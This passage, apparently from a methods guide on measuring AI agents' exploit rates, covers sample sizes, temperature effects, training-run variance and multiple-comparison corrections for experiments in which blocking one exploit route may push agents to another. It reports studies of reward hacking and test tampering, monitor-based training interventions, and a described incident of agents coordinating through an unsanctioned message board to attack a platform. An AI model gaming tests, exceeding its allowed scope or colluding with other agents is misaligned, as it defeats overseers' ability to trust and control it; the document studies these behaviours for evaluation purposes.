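The formula for paired tasks can help plan an experiment with the agent from the opening example. Suppose blocking a route doubles the agent's use of the alternative exploit. The rate rises from 20% to 40% on the exploitable tenth of tasks and stays at zero on the others, so the overall rate rises from 2% to 4%. These rates give $\omega^2 = 0.0036$ and $v_0+v_1 = 0.04$. The table shows the standard error of the measured rise for several ways of allocating 1,000 rollouts per arm.

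| Tasks | Rollouts per task in each arm | Error, same tasks in both arms | Error, different tasks in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.66 points | 0.76 points |
| 200 | 5 | 0.76 points | 1.14 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.87 points | 1.48 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1.06 points | 2.00 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.00 points | 4.29 points |

The usual formula for independent rollouts gives a standard error of 0.76 points for every row. When both arms use the same tasks, the standard error is no larger than that with up to about five repeats per task. With 10 tasks, the standard error equals the true rise, so the experiment has little chance of detecting it.

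Under the normal approximation, 80% power for a claim about new tasks takes about 860 tasks with one rollout per arm on each task, 150 tasks with ten, or 79 tasks with 100. The last design uses 7,900 rollouts per arm. With fewer than about 71 tasks, no number of repeats gives 80% power. These figures are rough because the whole effect comes from a few tasks. If the block raised the rate by the same amount on every task, $\omega^2$ would be zero and the division of rollouts between tasks and repeats wouldn't matter.

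More tasks and fewer repeats is therefore usually the better choice, but tasks cost money to build and check. Suppose a new task costs as much as $c$ rollouts. Minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives the best number of rollouts per task in each arm:

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{v_0+v_1}{\omega^2}\cdot\frac{c}{2}}.$$

In the example, the formula gives about 3 rollouts per task if a new task costs as much as 2 rollouts, and about 11 if it costs as much as 20. An evaluator who doesn't know $\omega^2$ can estimate it from a pilot, although a pilot on a few tasks gives only a rough value. Somewhat more rollouts per task than the formula gives are worth running, because one per task is too few for a per-task redistribution baseline.

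Some benchmarks already spread their runs over many tasks. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tests robot-controlling agents on 42 tasks with six episodes each, or 252 in total. If the ICC were 0.31 there too, those episodes would count as about 99 independent ones for estimating a single rate, compared with 27 for Gomez's 360. Gomez couldn't have spread the runs over more problems, because the benchmark Gomez used contained only nine suitable ones.

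### The unit of observation in the Reward Hacking Benchmark

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (May 2026) shows how hard it can be to identify the denominator of a reported rate. It tests 13 models on four families of tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs, with six steps in each family. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

Each model received 40 task instances, ten per family, and 35 chains of one to seven steps to complete in order. The paper counts each scored step as one observation when the steps are independent, but counts a chain of dependent steps as a single observation. With six steps per instance, this would make 275 observations per model (40 × 6 + 35). That total is inferred, but it fits the published confidence intervals. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's interval is 10.0% to 18.5%, which matches 38 exploits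 in 275 observations.

For a model with no exploits, the paper reports an upper limit of 1.3%, which is correct if all 275 observations are independent. But the six steps of an instance come from the same family and may share the same generated data, so an agent that behaves honestly on one is likely to do so on the others. If only the 40 instances and 35 chains are independent, the upper limit is 4.8%. The right figure is probably between the two. The evidence for a claim about new kinds of tasks is even weaker, because the benchmark contains only 24 kinds of step.

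The largest differences remain statistically significant after this correction. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training with DeepSeek-R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, had an exploit rate of 0.6%. Even if each model had only 75 observations, with 10 exploits for R1-Zero and 1 for V3, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.009.

Some of the published rates don't fit the stated number of runs. In a family with 60 standalone steps and about nine chains, one exploit would give a rate of about 1.4%, but 16 of the 52 rates for individual models and families lie between 0.3% and 1.2%. The lowest, 0.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on data pipelines, is smaller than one exploit in all 275 observations. The overall rates have the same problem to a lesser degree, since 0.6% of 275 is 1.65 exploits, which is not a whole number. Many more runs than stated would explain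 the small rates, but then the published intervals should be much narrower. The discrepancy remains unexplained, so the lowest family rates may be unreliable.

With hardening, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the published interval for the fall runs from 4.8 to 6.6 points. That is the interval that 3,575 independent observations per condition (275 for each of 13 models) would give. But the models all worked on the same tasks, and the effect must have differed between them, because a model that never cheats can't improve. If hardening removed the same 88% of exploits from every model, the published rates imply a margin of about 2.5 points each way for the average over new models, compared with the published 0.9, though the fall would still be clear.

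The 6.5% baseline is odd, since the 13 published rates average 4.6%. The benchmark also has harder versions of its tasks, on which the rates average 9.2%. A mixture of the two sets could produce 6.5%, but the paper doesn't describe the baseline that way.

The benchmark's finding about chain length has the least data behind it. Exploit rates reportedly rise sharply at chains of five steps, where they averaged 8.1%. Each model ran only five chains of each length, so its rate at any one length can only be a multiple of 20%. The 13 models ran 65 five-step chains in total, and 8.1% of 65 is about five. The exact confidence interval for 5 in 65 is about 3% to 17%. A longer chain also gives the agent more chances to cheat. An agent with a constant 1.7% chance of cheating at each step would cheat in about 8% of five-step chains.

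To compare standard and harder tasks, the paper uses a sign test that treats each model, rather than each step, as one independent observation. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder versions, giving a p-value below 0.001. However, the models all faced the same hard tasks. If those tasks happened to contain one unusually tempting shortcut, every model's rate would rise. The test is good evidence that the rise holds across models, but it provides little evidence about whether other hard tasks would have the same effect.

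### Agents that share an environment

Rollouts can also affect each other directly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an extreme case in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used a shared, unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026) reports, in a summary with the same title, that about 1,200 agents were involved from July 7 to 13, 2026. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, yet within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the evaluation.

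A count of how many of these agents cheated would cover 1,200 rollouts but far fewer independent observations. In a single group of 1,200, even an ICC of 0.01 gives a design effect of 13 and an effective sample size of 92. An ICC of 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to about 10. One group is not enough to estimate the ICC, because that requires measuring how results vary between groups.

Most of the messages were about tasks that no model had previously solved. Citing OpenAI's technical report, Gomez notes that these 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of what the agents discussed on the board. The rollouts were therefore probably most dependent on each other in tasks where honest work was least likely to succeed, and rerouting is likely to concentrate on the same kind of task.

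In a blocking experiment, if agents within an arm can communicate, one agent's discovery of a second exploit can raise the whole arm's rate. The experiment then has one observation per arm, however many agents it runs, and a large difference between arms might only mean that an agent in one arm happened to find an exploit. If agents can also communicate between arms, those in the open arm may learn exploits that blocked agents found, which would raise the open arm's rate and hide the rerouting.

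Evaluators can reduce the risk by giving each rollout a fresh container, as Gomez did, and removing anything that several rollouts can write to, such as a shared cache or package server. The OpenAI case shows that separate sandboxes aren't enough, so evaluators should also search the logs for traces of one rollout in another. Running the two arms side by side in random order keeps an outage or a model update from affecting only one of them.

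If the agents have to share an environment, perhaps because they will share one in deployment, the evaluators can run several isolated groups in each arm and compare the groups' rates. A permutation test on three groups per arm can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even if every blocked group has a higher rate than every open one. With four groups per arm, the smallest possible value is 0.029.

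Actions within a single rollout may not be independent either. Gomez reports that the UK AI Security Institute found out-of-scope behaviour in its own cyber evaluations by reviewing transcripts. Such a review produces a list of actions, and an agent that gets past one restriction may use the same method many times. If reviewers find 20 forbidden actions in 8 of 100 rollouts, the rate is 8% of rollouts, with an exact interval from 3.5% to 15.2%. The relative error is about 35%, based on 8 events. Counting the 20 actions as separate events would understate it as 22%.

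## Sampling temperature, random seeds and training runs

Even with the task and the agent held fixed, two rollouts usually differ, because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice is. At every step the model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

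$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature $T$ near zero gives almost all the probability to the top-scoring token, and a temperature above 1 gives less likely tokens a better chance (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026).

Suppose an agent chooses between honest work and an exploit with a single token, and the honest token has a logit 4 higher. The probability of the exploit is then $1/(1+e^{4/T})$, which is 1.8% at temperature 1, 0.33% at 0.7 and 4.4% at 1.3. Temperature therefore changes the rate the evaluator is trying to measure, as well as the noise around it. If the open arm ran at 0.7 and the blocked arm at 1, the measured rate would rise more than fivefold even if the block had no effect. With 1,000 rollouts per arm, a z-test would find that rise significant about nine times in ten.

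Temperature also changes the size of a real rise. In an earlier example, half of the open-arm rollouts used the blocked route and 2% used another, so the redistribution baseline was 4%. Suppose those are the probabilities of a single three-way choice at temperature 1. The softmax formula then gives the rates at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Other route, open arm | Other route, blocked arm | Rise | Rollouts per arm for 80% power |
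|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.52% | 1.06% | 0.5 points | 4,200 |
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 points | 1,140 |
| 1.3 | 4.1% | 8.0% | 3.9 points | 590 |

The block roughly doubles the rate in every row, but the increase in percentage points is about seven times as large at a temperature of 1.3 as at 0.7.

Many samplers also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens from most to least likely until their total probability reaches a limit such as 95%, then discards the rest. In the two-option example, the honest token has a probability of 98.2% at temperature 1, so a 95% limit removes the exploit. The evaluator would see no exploits in any number of rollouts, although the model assigns the exploit a probability of 1.8%.

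### Why long rollouts need not follow the formula

An agent chooses thousands of tokens in a rollout, and temperature affects every choice. Suppose the agent chooses the exploit with the probabilities above, but then needs 50 correct steps to carry it out, each with a 99% chance of success at temperature 1. If the same formula applies to each step, the rate of completed exploits is 0.31% at temperature 0.7, 1.1% at 1 and 1.0% at 1.3. Above temperature 1, the agent attempts the exploit more often but also makes more mistakes carrying it out.

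A higher temperature can harm honest work in the same way, and an agent that has broken its own code may be more likely to cheat. But it can also improve honest work. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview in a simple harness, it solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 solved about 64% at both 0.2 and 0.

The direction of temperature's effect also depends on which option the model is most likely to choose. If that option is the exploit, a higher temperature makes it rarer. The exploit may be the most likely choice on some tasks and an unlikely one on others, so the average rate across many tasks can rise or fall.

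### Measured effects of temperature

The most detailed measurements of the effect of temperature come from Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They put seven models in the role of a trading agent that could act on inside information, and sampled each model 300 times at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of samples at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6, and less often above that. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% at temperature 0 to about 30% at 0.7 and above. Mistral Small 3.2 stayed between 59% and 76%, declining slightly as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B stayed at essentially zero, although no violations in 300 samples is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2%.

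These curves don't fit a single choice between two options. If Qwen3's 30% at temperature 1 came from one such choice, the rate at 0.3 would be 5.6%. More than half of the increase had already happened by 0.3, so the rate there was at least 16%. DeepSeek's fall after 0.6 doesn't fit either, because in the two-option formula the probability of the less likely option only rises toward 50% as the temperature rises.

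Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured exploits directly in *Countdown-Code*. They trained models on arithmetic puzzles that the models could pass by tampering with the tests or with the puzzle itself. One 7-billion-parameter model cheated 96.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 85.0% at temperature 1, as one would expect when cheating is the most likely option. A 3-billion-parameter model trained differently cheated about 60% of the time at both temperatures.

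The larger model's choice of exploit is more relevant to rerouting. At temperature 0, all of its hacks exploited the tests. At temperature 1, 0.04% of its hacks changed the puzzle's target and 0.06% changed its input numbers. An evaluator who used only temperature 0 would have missed these other two routes.

Both of these studies looked at a single turn, and results from other work are mixed. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that two models responded almost the same way to the majority opinion in a group of agents at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. *ToolFailBench* (2026) reran one model on 1,000 tool-use tasks with a nonzero temperature. One measure of its tool use barely changed, from 75.5% to 75.6%. The number of runs that degenerated into repetition fell by about a third, from 34 to 22, but chance could explain this drop (p ≈ 0.1 if the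 runs are independent).

Among chatbots, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature 0, and higher rates as temperature rises. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent harmful requests to four models and found that their overall compliance was instead lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because more of the answers were incoherent. Yet Llama 3.1 8B's decisions flipped between runs on 23.6% of prompts at temperature 1, compared with 5.1% at temperature 0, so more variation between runs does not imply a higher rate of bad behaviour.

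Because these results vary so much, an evaluator can't infer the exploit rate at one temperature from the rate at another, and has to measure it using rollouts at the temperature of interest.

### Temperature zero does not give identical runs

Identical inputs often give different outputs even at temperature 0, where the sampler always takes the top-scoring token. Libert and colleagues found 16 violations (5.3%) in 300 samples of one prompt from DeepSeek at temperature 0. A deterministic system would have produced either 0 violations or 300.

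Much of the variation comes from rounding. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can determine which one scores higher, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token.

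Bjarnason and colleagues found the first token at which pairs of runs differed. For DeepSWE-preview in the simple harness, the median was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, which is still very early in a rollout. In one pair of runs by another model at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were the same, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first went straight to a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

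Some setups give more repeatable results. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination in agents' decisions, a small open-weights model on a local server at temperature 0 made almost exactly the same decisions each time. But each decision took a single request, which leaves much less room for runs to diverge than a long rollout does.

Temperature 0 is a poor choice for measuring rare exploits, even when it works as intended. Repeats of a task would be identical, so 100 rollouts would count as one. The measured rate would be the share of tasks on which the agent's most likely path is an exploit, so an agent with a 2% chance of cheating on each task would score 0%. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained its models at temperature 1 but by default evaluated them at 0, with one answer per task. This is good enough to detect an exploit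 that a model uses routinely, but it could miss one that the model uses only occasionally.

### When the provider fixes the setting

Some providers don't let users choose the temperature or the random seed, which is the number that starts the sampler's random draws. For three of its four models, AgentFairBench used a client that set the temperature itself and accepted no seed. The researchers therefore sent identical inputs two or three times and measured the variation in the answers instead of assuming a value for it.

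If a provider doesn't let evaluators adjust the temperature, a rerouting experiment can still compare its arms fairly by running both on the same service with the same settings. The result then applies to the model as the provider serves it, which may be the version that matters most, since users get the same one. The evaluator can't check how much the result depends on temperature in that model, but can repeat the experiment on an open-weights model with an adjustable temperature. The repeat shows whether the finding is sensitive to temperature in the open-weights model, which is only weak evidence about the provider's model.

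### Other sources of variation

Token sampling is only one reason why results differ, and researchers use the word "seed" for several of the others.

| Source | What differs | Do more rollouts in the same session average it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The random choice of each token | Yes |
| Task-instance seed | The names, data or files generated for a task | Only if they use new seeds |
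| Serving | Rounding, batching and hardware | Partly, because conditions may stay similar all session |
| Model updates | The weights or settings behind a model's name | No |
| Training seed | The random choices made while training the model | No |

Task-instance seeds can matter more than temperature. Libert and colleagues also reworded the insider-trading scenario without changing the decision or what was at stake. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3.3 70B broke the rules in 0% of samples under some company names and 88.7% under others. If the two arms of a blocking experiment drew different names, that alone could produce a large false effect. Using a single name in both arms would avoid this problem, but the result might not hold for any other name.

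If an evaluator uses the same sampling seed for all 100 rollouts of a task, the rollouts may be nearly identical. Using the same seed in both arms keeps the rollouts matched only until the agent in the blocked arm runs into the block.

### The spread of ordinary benchmark scores

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect of these sources while keeping the tasks and model weights fixed. They collected 60,000 rollouts across 12 configurations, using three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. Within each configuration, the best of ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce the spread.

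The range of scores over ten runs is larger than the typical gap between two runs. AgentFairBench gives a ratio of 2.7 for normally distributed scores, so the typical gap between two runs of the same agent would be about 0.8 to 2.2 points.

From the standard deviations between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full runs each agent needs for 80% power at the 5% level:

| Improvement to detect | Lowest standard deviation (0.7 points) | Median (1.5 points) | Highest (1.8 points) |
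|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a significance threshold of 0.001, the 36 runs become 77.

These figures don't apply to rare exploits, whose rates vary less between runs. At a 2% exploit rate, the standard deviation between independent 500-task runs is 0.63 points. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes 3,830 rollouts per arm, or just under 8 full runs, while the median column gives 36 runs. The lowest column fits this case by coincidence and wouldn't fit a much rarer or more common exploit.

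The table also assumes that both agents' results are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Success scores passed a test for normality in 11 of the 12 configurations, but the rates of rare exploits are far from normally distributed. At a rate of 0.2%, 37% of 500-task runs would have no exploits.

### When the training run is the unit

The claims so far have been about one finished model, but an evaluator might instead want to claim that a training method makes models reroute. Two models trained with the same method can behave differently because of random choices during training, and an evaluator can't learn how much they differ by running more rollouts from only one of them. For a claim about the method, each independently trained model counts as one observation. The copies in Beigi and colleagues' experiment all came from one checkpoint, so they share the same training history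 up to that point.

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, shows how large these differences can be. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that checked its solution. Without intervention, the trained models exploited the loophole in about 79% of evaluation rollouts. Some interventions used a monitor to flag suspected hacks during training, then either penalised them or excluded them from the update ("screening").

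Each setup had three training runs, each producing one model. Most models hacked either almost never or 40 to 60% of the time. With a penalty based on a monitor that was right 90% of the time, hacking averaged 15%, and one of the three runs produced a model that hacked. That model probably hacked about 45% of the time and the other two almost never, so the average doesn't match the rate of any of the three.

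The researchers averaged 30 scores for each evaluation problem (ten rollouts from each of the three models), compared these averages with the baseline's in a paired t-test, and required a p-value below 0.01. This treats the problems as the independent observations. The test can show that these three models differ from the three baseline models, but one unusual training run could produce a very small p-value if there are enough problems. A stricter threshold doesn't fix this, because the number of trained models is still three.

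If the training run is the unit of analysis, three models per method are too few to reach significance, because a permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, as with three isolated groups per arm. Getting below 0.01 takes at least five models per method. The exact interval for a method's chance of producing a hacking model is also very wide. It runs from 1% to 91% if one of the three models hacks, and from 0% to 71% if none do.

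In the benchmark, four training runs with screening and one with a penalty ended with more than 20% hacking. If each approach had 15 runs (five monitor settings with three seeds each), Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.33. These counts are therefore weak evidence that penalties are more reliable, although average hacking rates were also lower with penalties. The researchers warn that looking at a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion.

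*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in models fine-tuned with five random seeds each. On average, the Llama models gave more harmful answers at 0.7, but the results at the two temperatures overlapped so much across seeds that a researcher using only one seed could have concluded otherwise. The Mistral models showed no clear effect of temperature.

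### How many trained models a claim needs

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, give a formula for this problem. They studied methods that improve an agent by rewriting its prompts, skills or harness and leave the model's weights alone, but the statistics are the same. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance when one version of an agent is evaluated repeatedly, and $\tau^2$ the variance in true quality between versions from independent runs of a method. Detecting a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods then takes

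$$N \ge 2\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta}{\Delta}\right)^2(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$$

runs of each method. A claim about one fixed version involves only $\sigma^2$.

Across 1,030 independent runs, $\tau$ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. In published results, new methods led their closest competitors by a median of 3.4 points. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 5 runs per method on the least noisy benchmark and 23 on the noisiest.

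The same approach works for rerouting if the score is each model's rise in rerouting rate after blocking. Suppose blocking raises the rate from 2% to 4% on average in models trained with a particular method, and causes no average rise in models trained without it. Suppose also that the true rise varies between models in each group with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 100 rollouts per arm for each model, the evaluator needs about 35 models per group for 80% power. This falls to 18 with 1,000 rollouts per arm and 16 with 10,000, and more rollouts cannot reduce it further. The standard deviation of 2 points is an assumption, and an evaluator would need several trained models to estimate it.

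Few groups can afford to train that many models. Those that can't should limit their claims to the model they tested. A claim about that model alone is often sufficient for deciding whether to deploy it.

### A procedure for running the two arms

1. Use the same temperature, top-p limit, reasoning setting, token limit and harness in both arms, with the values planned for deployment if possible. Use the same task instances in both arms, and a new sampling seed for every rollout.

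2. Interleave the arms in time, for example by running small batches with open and blocked rollouts in random order. Suppose an unannounced update doubles the exploit rate from 2% to 4% halfway through the experiment. If the open arm ran first, the block would appear to have doubled the rate. With interleaved arms, both show about 3%.

3. Record the exact model version, the date and time of each rollout, and the versions of the harness and serving software. For open weights, also record a hash, a short code that changes if the file does. AgentFairBench did this for its local model. If the provider gives only a general model name, track the agent's success rate over time. It can reveal an update sooner than the exploit rate, because successes are usually much more common.

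4. Repeat the comparison at a second temperature, and plan its sample size separately. In the three-way example at the start of this section, 1,140 rollouts per arm give 80% power at temperature 1 but only about 31% at 0.7. A significant rise at one temperature and a non-significant one at the other therefore don't show that the agent reroutes only at the first. To support that claim, the evaluator has to test the difference between the two rises directly, and should state in advance whether to compare them in percentage points or as ratios. In the example, the rise in points is nearly four times as large at temperature 1, although the rate roughly doubles at both.

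## Testing several blocked routes at once

Evaluators often know of several routes and want to find out whether blocking each one leads agents to switch to another. With five routes, A to E, a natural design has one open arm and five blocked arms, each closing one route and leaving four alternatives. Comparing each alternative's rate in each blocked arm with its rate in the open arm takes 5 × 4 = 20 tests.

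Even if no block has an effect, each test has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. At 5% each, 20 independent tests would have a 64% chance ($1-0.95^{20}$) of at least one false alarm. Half of false alarms are falls, so the chance of at least one false rise would be 40%. With Fisher's exact test and about five exploits expected per arm for each alternative, the false alarm rate per test is only about 2%, and 20 tests would give at least one false alarm about 36% of the time.

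Published comparisons of AI systems have the same problem. *Steering RL Training* compared ten monitor-based interventions with one baseline on two measures, which also makes 20 tests. At its threshold of 0.01, 20 independent tests would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. This matters for borderline differences in the benchmark but hardly affects the largest ones.

### Why a shared open arm makes the tests dependent

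The 20 tests aren't independent, because they all use the same open arm. If by chance unusually few rollouts in the open arm use route C, then use of route C seems to rise in all four arms where it is still available, and an evaluator could mistake one low count for four separate findings.

When all arms are the same size and every test uses the same open-arm count, about half of the variance of each difference comes from the open arm. The correlation between the test statistics is then 0.5, the value Wason and Robertson (2020) used in their simulations in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*.

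This dependence makes false alarms cluster. In the example below, five tests at the 5% level have about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 23% if they were independent. But the chance of two or more is about 4%, compared with 2.3%. Several significant rises against one open arm are therefore weaker evidence than the same rises against separate open arms.

### An invented example

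In this invented experiment, each of the six arms has 2,000 independent rollouts, and no rollout uses more than one route. For brevity, the example combines the four alternatives in each blocked arm, which leaves five tests. The p-values come from two-sided z-tests.

| Blocked route | Open arm: uses of that route | Open arm: other routes | Blocked arm: other routes | Rise | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
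| A | 100 (5%) | 200 | 258 | 2.9 points | 0.0040 |
| B | 80 (4%) | 220 | 273 | 2.65 points | 0.0108 |
| C | 60 (3%) | 240 | 288 | 2.4 points | 0.025 |
| D | 40 (2%) | 260 | 281 | 1.05 points | 0.33 |
| E | 20 (1%) | 280 | 275 | −0.25 points | 0.82 |

The third column differs from row to row because each comparison leaves out the blocked route. This lowers the correlations between the tests to 0.26–0.44.

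Agents use route E too rarely for it to be worth blocking. Even if every stopped agent rerouted, detecting the rise from 14% to 15% would take about 19,500 rollouts per arm before any correction for multiple tests. Including such a route also makes the correction stricter for the other routes.

### Four ways to correct the tests

The Bonferroni method divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.01, and only A passes. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm, at or below 5%. The limit holds even when the tests depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) correctly calls the method assumption-free, while *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*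 (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) incorrectly says that it implicitly assumes independent tests.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and rejects at least as many hypotheses. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3 and so on, stopping at the first failure. A passes at 0.01 and B at 0.0125. C fails at 0.0167, so the evaluator can't claim a rise for C, D or E.

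Dunnett's method also controls the family-wise error rate, but uses the known correlation between tests that share the open arm. With five tests and a correlation of 0.5, a difference must exceed 2.51 standard errors, compared with 2.58 under Bonferroni. With the lower correlations in the example, the threshold is about 2.54. A step-down version works like Holm's, with slightly lower thresholds.

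The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The evaluator sorts the five p-values and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k \times 0.05/5$. That result and all results with smaller p-values count as significant. The third p-value, 0.025, is below its threshold of 0.03, so A, B and C are all significant.

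The table gives each threshold and whether the p-value passes it. A dash means that the method stopped before reaching that test.

| Blocked route | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Dunnett, step-down | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0040 | 0.010, yes | 0.010, yes | 0.011, yes | 0.010, yes |
| B | 0.0108 | 0.010, no | 0.0125, yes | 0.014, yes | 0.020, yes |
| C | 0.025 | 0.010, no | 0.0167, no | 0.018, no | 0.030, yes |
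| D | 0.33 | 0.010, no | – | – | 0.040, no |
| E | 0.82 | 0.010, no | – | – | 0.050, no |

Gelman and colleagues describe similar differences in a real case, a programme for premature and low-birth-weight infants at eight sites. The effect was significant at seven sites without correction, at six with false-discovery control and at five with Bonferroni.

### A hierarchical model

Gelman and colleagues prefer to change the estimates instead of the thresholds. Their hierarchical model treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates its mean and spread from the data. For rerouting, it makes sense to model the displaced share, because the possible rise depends on how often agents use the blocked route. Let $\hat d_i$ be the measured share for route $i$, with standard error $s_i$. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the true shares and $\tau$ their standard deviation. The model's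 estimate is then

$$w_i\,\hat d_i+(1-w_i)\,\mu,\qquad w_i=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_i^2}.$$

An estimate moves only slightly toward the mean if it is precise and most of the way if it is noisy. The table assumes $\tau$ is 20 percentage points. For simplicity, it ignores both the correlation among the estimates and the uncertainty in how often agents use each blocked route.

| Blocked route | Displaced share on its own | Standard error | Hierarchical estimate |
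|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 20 points | 60% |
| B | 66% | 26 points | 64% |
| C | 80% | 36 points | 66% |
| D | 53% | 54 points | 61% |
| E | −25% | 109 points | 59% |

The hierarchical estimates are compatible with nearly the same displaced share for every route. The significance tests detected rerouting from A and B but not from D and E, mainly because agents rarely use D and E. The nonsignificant results therefore don't show that agents fail to reroute from those two routes.

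However, the estimate of 59% for E comes almost entirely from the other routes. If E differs from them, for example because agents take it by accident, the estimate will not show the difference. Five routes are also too few to estimate $\tau$ well, so the evaluator should check how much the results change with other values of $\tau$.

Gelman and colleagues argue that true effects are almost never exactly zero, so we should worry about getting an effect's sign wrong or badly misjudging its size, rather than about false alarms. Partial pooling reduces both of those errors. But an effect of exactly zero is more plausible for rerouting than in their education example, because an agent that knows only one exploit has nothing to switch to. Partial pooling also doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, so it is better for estimating how much agents reroute than for proving that they do.

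### Matching the method to the claim

An evaluator who would claim that the agent reroutes if any of the five tests were significant needs to control the family-wise error rate, because a single false alarm could lead to a false claim. The same is true of an evaluator who tests all five routes and then names the ones with significant results. Holm's method is a good default because it works however the test results depend on one another. Dunnett's method has slightly more power but requires more calculation. If the plan names a single route in advance as the only basis for the claim, its test needs no correction.

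False-discovery control is better for choosing routes to study further, because a few false leads are acceptable if a later experiment will test each one again. Wason and Robertson make the same argument for early clinical trials, but they also show why some correction is still useful. In their example, 100 ineffective treatments and five effective ones go through trials with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. Without correction, the trials recommend an average of five ineffective treatments and four effective ones.

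In one set of simulations, the correction methods differed little with three treatments but diverged more when there were at least five. Both family-wise and false-discovery control made positive results much more trustworthy when few treatments worked, but family-wise control missed more of the effective treatments when most worked. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee originally assumed independent tests, but statisticians later extended it to some kinds of dependence.

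Some statisticians would often make no correction for multiple comparisons. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group*, argue that correction should not be required when distinct treatments share a control. Five separate experiments on five routes would need no joint correction, so arguably none should be needed when they are combined to save rollouts. Practice is also divided. *Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* found that 34 of 97 trials adjusted their sample size for multiple comparisons, 24 of them by Bonferroni and 3 by Dunnett's method.

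Skipping the correction is reasonable if each route has its own fix and the developers decide on each separately. A general claim that the agent reroutes needs a correction, because any one of the five results could have led to that claim. The five tests are also less like separate experiments because they share an open arm, and one unlucky count in that arm can affect all five results.

### What the corrections cost

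Stricter significance thresholds require more rollouts. At 80% power, a Bonferroni correction multiplies the required number by about 1.5 for five tests and 1.9 for 20. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 rollouts per arm for a single test, 1,700 per arm for each of five tests, and 2,170 per arm for each of 20.

These numbers give 80% power for any one named route. *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* distinguishes this marginal power from disjunctive power, the chance of detecting at least one effect, and conjunctive power, the chance of detecting them all. If all five effects were real and the tests independent, 80% power for each would give only a 33% chance of finding all five. An evaluator who lists the blocked routes where agents reroute should expect to miss some.

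### One pooled test first

A single pooled primary test largely avoids this problem. The evaluator takes each blocked arm's rate for its four alternatives, subtracts the open arm's rate for the same four, and averages the five differences. In the invented example, the average rise is 1.75 points.

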